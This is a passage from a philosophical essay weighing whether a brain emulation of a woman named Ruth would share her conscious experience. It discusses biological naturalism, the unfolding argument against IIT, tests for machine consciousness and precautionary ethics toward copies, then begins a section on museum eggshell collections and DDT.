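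Regulating in advance requires prediction. According to a family of theories called predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses the differences between expected and actual signals to improve the guess. It can also act to make the signals match the guess. Seth thinks the contents of conscious experience are the brain's best guesses. A guess about a cup on the table is mainly useful for finding out what is there, while a guess about the inside of the body is mainly useful for control, because the expected blood pressure, for example, can serve as a target. He thinks this difference helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences present objects in space. He also suggests that a formless feeling of being alive may underlie all these experiences.

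So far, Seth has argued for the epistemic form of his view, that we can understand human experience only if we remember that people are living things that have to keep themselves alive. A functionalist could accept this and give Ruth's emulation a simulated body to look after.

The ontological form is the claim that experience depends on the living material. Seth points out that even single cells, including neurons, must regulate themselves to stay alive. In one study he cites, some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same spike could be both a signal and a form of maintenance. Cells also continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, a property called autopoiesis that computers lack. Seth concludes that in living things there may be no clean division between the material and what it does. If so, someone copying Ruth could not copy the function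 without the material.

His last step uses the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It measures how surprising a sensory signal s is by

surprise(s) = −ln p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of the signal according to the system's own model. If Ruth's model gives a normal temperature reading a probability of 0.5 and a dangerous one a probability of 0.001, their surprise values are about 0.7 and 6.9. A creature that keeps its average surprise low tends to stay in the states that keep it alive. It can't measure surprise directly, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing this quantity amounts to reducing prediction errors. Metabolism also involves minimizing a quantity called free energy, in this case the one physicists use in thermodynamics, and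 Seth suggests that the two kinds of minimization may in some physical sense be the same thing.

This is the weakest part of the argument, and he acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means. He cites, among other results, Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But the same minimum applies to a computer chip at the same temperature, so it doesn't set living things apart.

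Seth also describes a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane, who thinks that electromagnetic fields from mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, help to generate conscious states. Lane suggests that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that produce these fields. If he is right about anaesthetics, experience depends very closely on metabolism. But it would take further evidence to show that the fields are part of the experience, because a computer's programs also stop when its power is cut, and the power supply is not part of the programs.

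The epistemic form also faces a more general doubt. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* argues that careful attention to bodily processes makes no progress on the hard problem, the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. Seth's account might explain why fear feels bad and a cup looks round, but it may not explain why regulating a body comes with any experience, since a thermostat also regulates something and presumably feels nothing. Seth expects the mystery to fade as scientists get better at explaining and predicting particular features of experience, as the mystery of life did.

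### Responses to Seth

Some of Seth's critics argue against a stronger view than his. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to his using prediction and free energy to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness, but he says in his article that he is not trying to show that a conscious artefact is impossible. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. This is a reason to be cautious about ruling materials out, but limits may exist even if nobody can yet say where they are.

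Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that biology matters but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation. He describes a male funnel-web spider that lives in a den and ambushes passing prey. Staying there minimizes surprise, but no female will come to him, so he has to leave and face more uncertainty to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and get no feedback on whether the timing was good. Good timing makes the release successful, but it doesn't make the coral's later sensations more predictable.

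Seth had answered a similar objection in his book *Being You*, where he wrote that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same. His examples are convincing evidence against the idea that all action serves prediction. They are weaker evidence against the claim that neurons maintain themselves as they signal, because that claim doesn't depend on the idea about prediction.

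In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner doubts that the properties Seth discusses belong only to living things. Engineers already build AI systems that use predictive processing and chips that run in continuous time. So if a biological naturalist names a definite property, somebody may soon build a machine that has it. If she instead keeps switching to whichever properties machines still lack, her theory is defined only by the current limits of technology.

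In his article, Seth largely accepts the first option. He says artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like, and he allows for life that isn't based on carbon. An emulation of Ruth on hardware that maintained and rebuilt itself might then qualify. Kleiner prefers to define biological naturalism as the view that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. On this definition, an engineer couldn't learn from any specification, however long, what to put into Ruth's copy. But the definition also gives no way to find out what the copy lacks. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel similarly complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property they think computers lack or why it matters.

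*Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) makes the constitutive claim that conscious experience consists fundamentally in bodily experience, so a vat or an artificial system could not replace the body. The paper supports this with a formal model in which organisms first sort states of the world into attractive and repulsive, and only later build neutral representations, such as "red", out of these reactions. However, the model's basic definitions refer to states, programs and tasks, but not to cells or metabolism, and some of the results come from Bennett's thesis, *How To Build Conscious Machines*. The argument therefore seems to support the need for a certain kind of self-organizing body more than the need for living flesh.

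### Fine timing and electric fields

Godfrey-Smith's case for biology depends on the details of how brains work. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he objects to the way philosophers talk about a "perfect" simulation of a brain. He thinks there is no good answer to how closely such a simulation would have to match the brain's timing, because there are only degrees of similarity.

He favours a picture from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, in which brains combine two kinds of electrical activity. Spikes travel from one neuron to the next, and voltage also oscillates across large groups of cells. These oscillations are too weak to set off spikes by themselves, but they make some neurons more likely to fire and others less likely. The spikes also affect the oscillations. If a neuron fires slightly later, it may contribute to the activity of a different group.

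Small delays can have large effects. Suppose a neuron fires only if two signals reach it within 2 milliseconds of each other, and they normally arrive 1.5 milliseconds apart. If a surgeon replaces the source of the later signal with a chip that is 1 millisecond slower, the gap grows to 2.5 milliseconds and the neuron does not fire.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that replacing neurons with chips would always cause some changes, inside the brain and in behaviour, even if a hand at first moved only a millimetre differently. This is a reason to doubt that a chip could do a neuron's job, as Chalmers's replacement arguments for organizational invariance require. Seth adds an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an impossibly large number of places.

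A functionalist could respond by asking for a more detailed emulation. But Godfrey-Smith denies that calculating the oscillations would be enough. A computer might store the voltage at each point in the brain and update the numbers very quickly, but he thinks a conscious system needs a physical version of the process, with the right kind of relations between its parts. He is claiming that the brain's electrical activity is part of what consciousness consists of. He offers this as his bet and does not claim to have proved it.

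### How much the brain's noise can excuse

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers the worry about timing by pointing out that brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and the person would still have behaved reasonably. A brain that tolerates noise can't depend on unlimited precision, so a simulation needs to match the timing only as closely as the noise allows, perhaps with a similar pattern of noise added.

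Chalmers argues that humanlike simulations are possible in general, so he only needs to simulate some way that a human being might have been. Ruth's family would want a simulation of Ruth in particular. His argument can be adapted for them, because a copy whose neurons varied as much as hers do, and in the same way, would do what Ruth herself might have done.

The copy would still have to avoid small errors that consistently go in one direction. Suppose the timing of one of Ruth's neurons varies randomly by about 1 millisecond, and the copied neuron is on average 0.01 milliseconds late. The delay would be too small to detect in a single spike. But random variations tend to cancel out, and over 40,000 spikes the uncertainty in the average falls to 1/√40,000, or 0.005 milliseconds, which is half the delay. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker according to which of two neurons fires first,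 so the effects of a slight bias might add up in a brain. The copy's average timing may therefore have to be much more accurate than the timing of any one spike.

The greater limitation is that noise in a variable shows only how precisely a copy must reproduce it, not whether the copy can leave it out. A garden survives large weekly changes in rainfall, but a model of the garden with no rain will soon be badly wrong. Similarly, noise in spikes gives no reason to leave out cortisol or electric fields. The worm's wiring diagram omitted neuropeptides, and measuring its synapses more precisely would not have corrected that omission.

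To show that a variable can safely be left out, someone has to vary it across its normal range and find no effect distinguishable from noise. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on slices of rat brain. They applied weak electric fields, similar in strength to those a brain produces, and found that slowly changing fields altered when neurons fired. This is a good reason to include such fields in an emulation, but it doesn't show whether the emulation needs a real field or only numbers that have the same effect on the simulated neurons.

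Chalmers thinks a numerical simulation could be enough for consciousness. When a computer simulates an oscillation, parts of the machine affect one another in an oscillating pattern, so he says the computer replicates the structure of the brain's dynamics rather than merely representing it. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level of abstraction in the dynamics matters for consciousness. He raises the same issue about the experience of a hot shower, asking whether the brain has to be warmed or only has to represent warmth. Noise can't help decide this, because a warm brain and a program that calculates its temperature could be equally noisy.

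### People who lose part of the body's contribution

Illness and surgery sometimes remove part of what the body normally does for the brain, and these cases bear on all three claims. In 1971, an illness damaged the nerves of Ian Waterman, then 19, and he lost his sense of touch and limb position from the neck down. He could still feel pain and temperature, and he taught himself to walk again by watching his limbs and planning each movement. The loss transformed his experience of his body, as expected if the causal claim is true, but he remained fully conscious, so those signals are not needed to sustain experience.

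Control of the body seems no more necessary. People with locked-in syndrome, usually after a stroke in the brainstem, can often move only their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed such people in a 2011 study. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. People who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply, but even the unhappy ones were conscious. However, most people with the syndrome can still feel their bodies, so they have lost control of the body but not sensory input from it.

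Evidence about emotion is less clear. In 1966 George Hohmann, a psychologist himself paralysed, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries. Many reported weaker anger and fear than before, especially those with injuries high on the spine, which cut off more of the body from the brain. Later studies often found little or no loss. Even the original result would show only that bodily signals strengthen some emotions. The men still received signals through the vagus nerve, which runs outside the spinal cord, and through hormones in the blood.

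In 2014 Hyeong-Dong Park and colleagues showed people a pattern so faint that they saw it only about half the time. The brain's response to the heartbeats just before the pattern appeared helped predict whether they would see it. In 2020 Esra Al and colleagues reported that people were less likely to notice a weak electrical pulse on a finger while the heart was contracting than while it was relaxing. These findings support the causal claim. An emulation without a heartbeat might see and feel faint things differently from Ruth, though programmers could supply a simulated one.

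Such experiments can't show that a heartbeat is necessary, and there is direct evidence that it isn't. In 2011 surgeons in Texas removed Craig Lewis's failing heart and replaced it with two pumps that moved his blood in a continuous flow. He had no heartbeat or pulse, but he woke up and talked to his family, and he lived for about five weeks.

Blood chemistry can produce an experience that the senses do not. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2013) studied three people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. One of them had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. All three panicked when they inhaled air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and the brain can detect this without the eyes or ears. If the makers of Ruth's emulation connected only the nerves from her sense organs, they would leave out this source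 of terror. This is again evidence that the body causes experience, but it does not settle what the terror consists in.

A rare operation for severe epilepsy comes closer to testing an isolated brain. Surgeons disconnect most of the cortex on one side but leave it in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that the disconnected cortex showed slow waves like those of deep sleep while the patient was awake. This suggests that living tissue needs more than a good blood supply to produce normal waking activity. But the operation also cuts the tissue off from the other half of the brain and from the parts of the brainstem that keep the cortex awake, so the sleep-like state may have nothing to do with losing the body.

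Removing a body part can't distinguish the sustaining claim from the constitutive one, because both imply that experience would stop if a necessary part were gone. Replacing the part with something different is more informative. Lewis's pumps did the heart's work without being alive, and cochlear implants let many deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve in place of damaged ear cells. These cases make it unlikely that experience consists partly in the living tissue of the heart or inner ear, but they do not rule out that it needs some living body, even if no single organ has to be alive.

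All of these people also had a living brain, whose cells were using oxygen and glucose and rebuilding themselves. Neurons stop working within minutes without oxygen, so no patient can show what a brain would experience if it kept all its usual activity without metabolism. An emulation on a computer would be the first system with a brain's organization but none of its chemistry.

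## How the equivalence of a copy could be tested

Suppose technicians have emulated Ruth's brain on a computer and tell her son that the copy has the same kind of experience she has. They are claiming both that the copy preserves some structure, S, such as the causal organization of her neurons, and that her experience depends on S. Either claim could be false even if the other is true, and then her son would have no good reason to believe that the copy has the same kind of experience.

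The two claims need different evidence. To test the first, engineers could send magnetic pulses into Ruth's brain before the scan, record the response, and later apply simulated pulses to the copy. A close match would be evidence that they had captured the organization of her neurons, but it wouldn't show that experience depends on that organization. To test the second, scientists have to find out how experience varies with different features of a brain, mainly by studying people who can describe what they experience. Those studies can't show whether the technicians left a neuropeptide out of Ruth's copy.

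### Putting numbers on the two claims

A simple calculation shows how the claims combine. The weights below are illustrative, not estimates. Each is the probability that a person gives to one of three views of consciousness. The simplifying assumptions are that exactly one view is right and that a copy needs only to meet that view's requirement.

| View | Weight | Chance that the copy meets the requirement | Product |
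|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-level functionalism | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Integrated information theory (IIT) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A biological view | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.465 |

The 0 reflects IIT's conclusion that ordinary computers are not conscious. The 0.05 allows for a small chance that the copy's hardware is life-like in whatever way matters.

Suppose the copy lives with Ruth's family for a year and behaves exactly as she would. This might raise the probability that it has her neurons' organization from 0.9 to 0.98, which is a rise in the odds from 9 to 1 to 49 to 1. For that, the behaviour would have to be more than five times as probable from a copy with that organization as from one without it. The total would rise to only 0.505, and even certainty about the organization would raise it to only 0.515.

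The weights haven't changed, because all three views predicted the same behaviour. A supporter of IIT expects an accurate emulation to talk like Ruth, just as a functionalist does. Observing behaviour can shift the weights only if the views make different predictions about it. For example, someone might hold a biological view on which fine electrical timing matters and computers can't reproduce its effects. If perfect behaviour were half as probable on that view as on the other two, the view's weight would fall from 0.3 to about 0.18 and the total would rise to about 0.585. But its supporters would have to commit to the prediction beforehand. Lerchner makes no such prediction, since he thinks a simulation can track a process without reproducing it.

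The family could also improve the odds without learning anything about which view is right. If engineers moved the emulation to hardware with a physical component for each neuron, and the new hardware had a 0.8 chance of meeting IIT's requirement, the total would rise from 0.505 to 0.665.

### Asking the copy

An accurate emulation of Ruth will say that it is conscious, whether or not it feels anything, because it contains a working model of whatever caused her to say so. A copy that denied having any experience would suggest that the technicians had made a mistake.

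Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter" to settle the matter. He predicts that most people will stop worrying about it once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. Few will then seriously believe that these people lack consciousness, he thinks, and doing so will come to seem like believing that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies. He may well be right about what people will believe, but they would be just as convinced if IIT were true.

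The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed the AI Consciousness Test to make a machine's answers better evidence of whether it is conscious. Developers keep the machine away from the internet and from human discussions of consciousness, then ask it questions that people find easy because they know what experience is like. For example, they might ask whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program or, as Schneider suggests in *Artificial You*, whether it understands the idea of reincarnation. If the machine grasps such ideas without having learned them from people, the best explanation may be that it is drawing on its own experiences.

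A copy of Ruth could not take this test fairly. Ruth has heard about ghosts and heaven since childhood, and an accurate emulation would remember this. If the technicians deleted those memories to make the test fair, the copy would be less like her.

### Schneider's chip test

Schneider's other test is better suited to copies of people. Surgeons suppress the activity of a small region of a patient's brain and have a silicon chip take over its function. The patient then introspects and reports whether any part of her experience is missing. If so, the surgeons stop. If they eventually replace the whole brain and she never notices a loss, Schneider would conclude that this kind of chip can support consciousness.

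Each chip has to replace a smaller part of the brain than any theory under consideration regards as the seat of consciousness. Otherwise, one operation might remove all the patient's experience and leave nobody to notice the loss. Only a long series of failures despite good engineering would count against silicon as a material, because a single failure might be due to a badly made chip.

This test resembles the gradual replacement that Chalmers imagined, but he assumed that each chip did exactly what the old neuron did, so we would know in advance what the patient would say. Schneider thinks real chips will always differ from neurons at a fine enough scale. A patient might therefore notice a change, which makes the test worth running.

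Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that both of her tests have an "audience problem". Anyone who would trust a wholly silicon brain's report that it was conscious doesn't need the chip test. The test is for people who think such a report might be wrong. But if they distrust what the patient says after the last operation, they have little reason to trust what she said after the previous one, when nearly all her brain was already silicon. Replacing the brain gradually may not help, since people can slide into an error more easily when a change is gradual.

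Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the problem arises on any view of introspection. Some philosophers think genuine introspection of an experience can't be mistaken, because the judgement contains the experience it is about. A doubter who accepts this will ask whether a half-silicon patient is genuinely introspecting or only producing the right words, while one who thinks introspection is fallible will ask whether the patient is mistaken.

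In one thought experiment, Ruth's brain has a module for introspection, which detects whether she is thirsty by querying another region. If surgeons replace that region with a chip that sends back nearly the same answer, Ruth will say that she still feels thirsty, whether the chip supports the feeling or only sends the signal.

The objection is weaker when the chip is a poor imitation. If Ruth reports that her thirst has disappeared, the surgeons have learned that their chip lacks something, perhaps a chemical output they didn't know about. The chip test is therefore quite a good way to find missing parts, and so to check the first claim. It helps check the second only for people with particular views. For example, someone who believes that losing an experience always disturbs the signals that reach introspection would be reassured if the patient didn't complain.

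### Joining a brain to an artificial hemisphere

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing half a brain instead of a small region. Each hemisphere mainly processes the opposite side of what a person sees. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry observed that patients seemed to have two independent streams of consciousness after surgeons had cut the main connection between their hemispheres. Watanabe suggests using this to test a theory of consciousness by building an artificial hemisphere that includes the mechanism the theory proposes, connecting it to a living hemisphere in the way the two natural ones connect, and seeing whether the person has visual experience on the machine's side.

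His laboratory at the University of Tokyo argues that nobody can detect consciousness in a machine by watching it from outside or examining its workings, so somebody has to connect their own brain to it. If that person experiences the machine's half of the visual field, the laboratory concludes that a stream of visual consciousness has arisen in the artificial hemisphere.

The device's natural kind of connection is meant to distinguish it from existing implants. A cochlear implant sends signals to the brain, which does the hearing, so nobody takes a deaf person's success with one as evidence that the implant hears. Watanabe's test would be more informative if the living hemisphere received too little information to build a detailed picture of the machine's side. A detailed experience of that side would then be hard to attribute to the living hemisphere alone.

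It would be hard to know whether the artificial hemisphere produced any experience. Even if it produced none, it could still send the living hemisphere signals that make the person believe they see a complete scene. The person would then be sincere but wrong, as in Anton syndrome. Watanabe could answer that he would be the subject as well as the experimenter, and would know the experience directly. But if he saw only half the scene and was convinced that he saw all of it, he would report the same result.

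Even a genuine success would be evidence only about a machine joined to a living brain, and Ruth's copy would have no living half. Mogensen, replying to Chalmers, allows that some activity produces experience only as part of a larger whole. An artificial hemisphere might therefore contribute to experience while attached to Watanabe's brain but have none when attached to another machine.

### Checking for indicators

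Another approach is to look inside the copy for features that theories associate with consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of 14 such features for assessing AI systems. The list includes feedback in perception, a limited-capacity workspace that shares information across the system, and a way for the system to monitor its own perceptions. A system with more of these features is a better candidate for consciousness, regardless of how well it talks.

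The method would help Ruth's family tell an emulation from a language model trained on her diary, even if the language model was charming in conversation. An accurate emulation would have essentially every listed feature that Ruth has, so a good score would be further evidence that the technicians had copied her brain's organization.

A good score would not show that this organization is enough for experience. As *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* observes, the list assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The score could therefore raise the 0.9 in the calculation above, but not the 0.5. The same chapter points out that nobody has defined a global workspace precisely enough to decide whether an arbitrary system contains one. If a lookup table gave all Ruth's answers, no behaviour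 could show whether it had a workspace.

### The unfolding argument

Tests of a copy do little to change the weights because systems with different internal structures can behave alike. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turned this into an objection to a whole class of theories, which they call causal structure theories. These identify consciousness with a particular way in which a system's parts interact. IIT is one, and recurrent processing theory, which identifies consciousness with feedback between brain areas, is another. The argument goes as follows:

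1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, and ultimately on what people report about their experience.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how brain activity and consciousness are related.
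5. Causal structure theories are therefore false if their supporters accept that a system without feedback can be conscious, and untestable if they insist that it can't.

Stimulating a brain with electrodes does not avoid the problem, because the current from the electrodes is just another input.

Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with an implant that has no feedback. The implant receives and sends the same patterns of nerve signals as the old tissue, so the rest of the brain can't detect the difference, and the patient describes sounds just as she did before. If integrated information theory (IIT) implies that her hearing has changed, no report from her could confirm it.

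They also show how to raise a system's φ, IIT's measure of consciousness, without changing its outputs. An engineer can take a network with no feedback, insert a highly integrated device that scrambles the signals, and follow it with another network that unscrambles them. The system's φ can then be as high as the engineer likes. With a suitable device, the system would report seeing a picture of a cat while IIT implied that it was smelling ham.

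The unfolded version of the two-bit machine worked only for a limited number of steps. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions another way to remove the feedback, called Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which rebuilds a finite-state machine as a series of simpler machines, each affecting only the ones after it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on this limit, though an unfolded human brain would probably be far too big to build.

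### How far the problem spreads

Doerig and colleagues conclude that scientists should prefer functionalist theories, such as global workspace theory, because unfolding a system does not change its function. In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue that the problem affects many more theories.

An experiment on consciousness can be described as a comparison between a prediction and an inference. The experimenter uses a theory to predict what someone experiences from data about what is happening inside them, such as a brain scan. The experimenter also infers what the person experiences from other data, usually the person's report. If the prediction and the inference disagree, the result counts against the theory.

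Suppose that two systems both report seeing red. A theory predicts from their internal data that the first sees red and the second sees nothing. An experimenter infers from their matching reports that both see red, so either the theory or the experimenter is wrong about the second system. Kleiner and Hoel call replacing the first system with the second a substitution, because the prediction changes while the report stays the same. They prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, a substitution exists for every possible report. It follows that either the theory is already false or every inference from a report to an experience is mistaken. The proof's only assumption about the theory is that it doesn't make the same prediction about everything.

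A theorist could avoid this by defining experience so that it must match reports. Prediction and inference would then always agree, so no experiment could count against the theory, and their agreement would not be evidence for it. Kleiner and Hoel think this may be true of some versions of global workspace theory.

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, as he states it, avoids the problem because it makes no prediction about systems that lack Ruth's organization, such as an unfolded version of her brain. A functionalist who also claims that a giant lookup table would feel nothing faces the same problem as a supporter of IIT, because the table would give the same answers as Ruth.

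### Replies to the unfolding argument

Several of IIT's defenders reject the fourth premise or restrict what it rules out. *A response to the unfolding argument* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2020), a blog post, summarises one published defence, which suggests that researchers may fairly use what they know about a person's internal structure when comparing that person with an unfamiliar system. People ordinarily reason this way. Someone who discovers that a voice on the telephone is a recording stops attributing feelings to it, even though the sound hasn't changed.

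*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* offers a related reply. Healthy adults know firsthand that their reports correspond to experiences, so scientists can test a theory on them. An unfolded system provides no such check, so its reports can't refute a theory. On this account, scientists first find the theory that best explains human experience in detail, including how space seems extended and time seems to flow. They then apply it to systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust.

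Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT undermines this reply. If IIT is right, the level and content of consciousness can both change without affecting anything measurable, including what people say. People would then have no reason to trust reports of experience, but IIT's starting points come from such reports.

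The disagreement is about how far scientists may extend a theory beyond the cases in which they can test it. They do this successfully in other fields, as when astronomers apply physics tested on Earth to the centres of stars, although astronomers can check the results against starlight. For consciousness, the human evidence is also open to two interpretations. Doerig and colleagues accept that measures related to φ may be good markers of consciousness in people. Their explanation is that a brain has to fit inside a skull, and a network with feedback usually needs far fewer neurons than one without it to do the same job. Feedback and consciousness might then go together in people even if consciousness depends on what the brain does and not on how it is wired.

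To separate these explanations, someone would need a system that did what a brain does without the feedback, and an independent way of knowing what that system experienced. Input–output evidence can't provide that independent knowledge. It can therefore support or weaken IIT as a theory of human brains, but it can't show that the theory is right about a machine that behaves like Ruth.

### What experiments on people can settle

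Doctors already have something like a consciousness meter for patients who cannot speak. They send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response. The result is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients, and highest in people who are awake. An accurate emulation of Ruth would score well, because its simulated neurons would respond as hers did. But a supporter of IIT regards the score as a surrogate for the causal structure of the physical parts, which it tracks in living brains. A computer running the emulation would get the same score without having that structure.

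Experiments on people can still produce evidence against theories. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, published a test of IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, the version of global workspace theory that describes the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed in advance which results would count against their theories. The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It measured their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors around the head or, in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, electrodes inside the skull.

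IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the brain would represent a picture and stay synchronized with one another for as long as the picture was visible. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would represent what people saw, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

Both theories had some success. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as IIT's supporters had predicted, but the consortium did not find the sustained synchronization they also expected. Some information about the pictures appeared in the prefrontal cortex, as the workspace theorists had predicted, but other details were missing, such as which way a face was turned. The burst of activity these theorists expected when the picture vanished was mostly absent.

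These are real difficulties for both theories, and they show that scientists can test at least some of what the theories imply about brains. However, the participants saw all the pictures clearly, so the experiment compared different kinds and durations of experience rather than comparing experience with its absence. According to an article in Scientific American, the two theories also reach opposite conclusions about engineered artefacts, but the experiment did not test those conclusions because every participant had a living brain. A supporter of either theory could also give up a prediction about where consciousness arises in the brain and keep the theory's account of what consciousness is.

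Evidence from people can still matter more to Ruth's family than another year with the copy. If a future experiment produced a result half as probable under IIT as under the other two views, IIT's weight would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11, and the others would rise to about 0.56 and 0.33. If the copy had already behaved perfectly, the total would rise from 0.505 to about 0.56 without anyone examining the copy again. That increase is larger than the one from the year of perfect behaviour.

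### Judging from similarity

Nobody can directly observe another person's experiences, but people are confident that others have them. They usually justify this by inference to the best explanation. Other people behave as I do when I am in pain, and they have similar nerves and a similar origin, so the simplest explanation is that they feel pain too. Ruth's son could reason in the same way about her copy.

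But other people resemble him in behaviour, organization, material and origin, while the copy resembles him only in behaviour and organization. He has never met anyone who had some of these similarities without the others, so he can't tell from his experience of other people which ones support the inference.

Chalmers replies that the difference in material is no reason for special doubt, since nobody understands how neurons produce experience either. He knows of no principled difference that would allow biological systems to be conscious but not silicon ones, so he thinks the default should be that both can be. This is a fair answer to someone who merely finds a conscious computer hard to imagine. It is less persuasive as an argument for the default, because we know that neurons can produce experience but do not know whether silicon can.

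### Agnosticism and its limits

The philosopher Tom McClelland argues that scientific evidence about consciousness comes from living creatures and doesn't show whether the findings extend to systems made in a very different way. In his view, claiming that an artificial system is or isn't conscious therefore goes beyond the evidence. He recommends agnosticism, though he doesn't claim that the question can never be answered.

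Campero and colleagues also doubt that anyone can settle the issue conclusively, but they recommend dividing one's confidence among the possibilities. This differs less from agnosticism than it seems to. An agnostic might refuse to give functionalism a weight of 0.5 and say only that the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For a copy that has behaved perfectly, the total would then also lie roughly between 0.2 and 0.8. That range is a better description of what people know than 0.505, and another year of good behaviour would hardly narrow it.

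Even if we do not know the answer, someone has to decide whether engineers may copy Ruth's pain along with the rest of her, and whether they may delete the copy.

### Precaution towards the copy

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, proposed in a 2014 article on its ethics that people should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. On this principle, researchers who would give painkillers to a laboratory mouse should do the equivalent for an emulated one. That might be easier than treating a real mouse, because a programmer could block the simulated pain without the side effects of a drug.

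The principle does not require believing that the emulation is conscious. A 0.465 chance that Ruth's copy suffers when tormented is ample reason not to torment it. Campero and colleagues likewise say that any remaining confidence in digital consciousness is enough to make it worth attention. But Ruth would find little reassurance in the same probability if someone proposed to destroy her brain and keep the copy as a replacement.

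Blocking a pain signal as a precaution takes little effort. Running every copy indefinitely, or giving copies property and votes, requires greater sacrifices, which benefit nobody if the copies have no experience. A sensible policy might therefore protect copies from severe suffering on slight evidence, but require stronger evidence before granting them rights that involve such sacrifices.

The remaining 0.535 is the chance that the copy doesn't have the same kind of experience as Ruth. It could still have a different kind, especially if functionalism is true and the technicians reproduced most but not all of her organization. The chance that it has some experience is therefore higher than 0.465, though the calculation doesn't show by how much.

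This matters most for early copies, which are likely to be faulty. If an engineer finds that the copy mistakes Ruth's son for her brother, he has good evidence that it is not equivalent to her, but the mistake is no evidence that it isn't frightened.

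## Keeping or giving up the original when the record may be incomplete

Treating a copy gently requires little sacrifice, and people can change their minds later. Giving up an original is usually irreversible, and people often have to decide before anyone knows what the record lacks. Museums have long faced this problem because they own millions of objects that people collected for one reason and scientists later needed for another. Birds' eggs are the best-known example.

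### Eggshells and DDT

Egg collectors made a small hole in each egg, emptied it and kept the shell. Their hobby peaked between the 1890s and the 1930s, as Marini, Hall and colleagues (2020) report in *The five million bird eggs in the world's museum collections*. Most early research on the shells was about their colour, pattern and shape.

In the 1950s, people who monitored peregrine falcons in Britain kept finding broken eggs. Ratcliffe (1967), in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, counted three breakages in 109 nests examined between 1904 and 1950 (about 3 per hundred), and 47 in 168 nests from 1951 to 1966 (about 28 per hundred). Sparrowhawk and golden eagle eggs were breaking too. The parents seemed to be destroying most of the eggs, so the cause might have been a change in behaviour, but Ratcliffe wondered whether the shells had become thin.

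He could not measure the thickness of the old shells without breaking them, so he weighed them and calculated an index:

index = weight of shell (mg) / (length × breadth of egg (mm²)).

According to *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017), on the blog Birds Outside My Window, the average for British peregrine eggshells stayed at about 1.82 for more than 125 years, then fell 16 per cent to 1.53 after 1947. Ratcliffe's fuller 1970 study, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, reported that relative shell weight fell by 19.1 per cent in peregrines, 17.2 per cent in sparrowhawks and 9.9 per cent in golden eagles. Buzzards, ravens and several other species showed no significant change.

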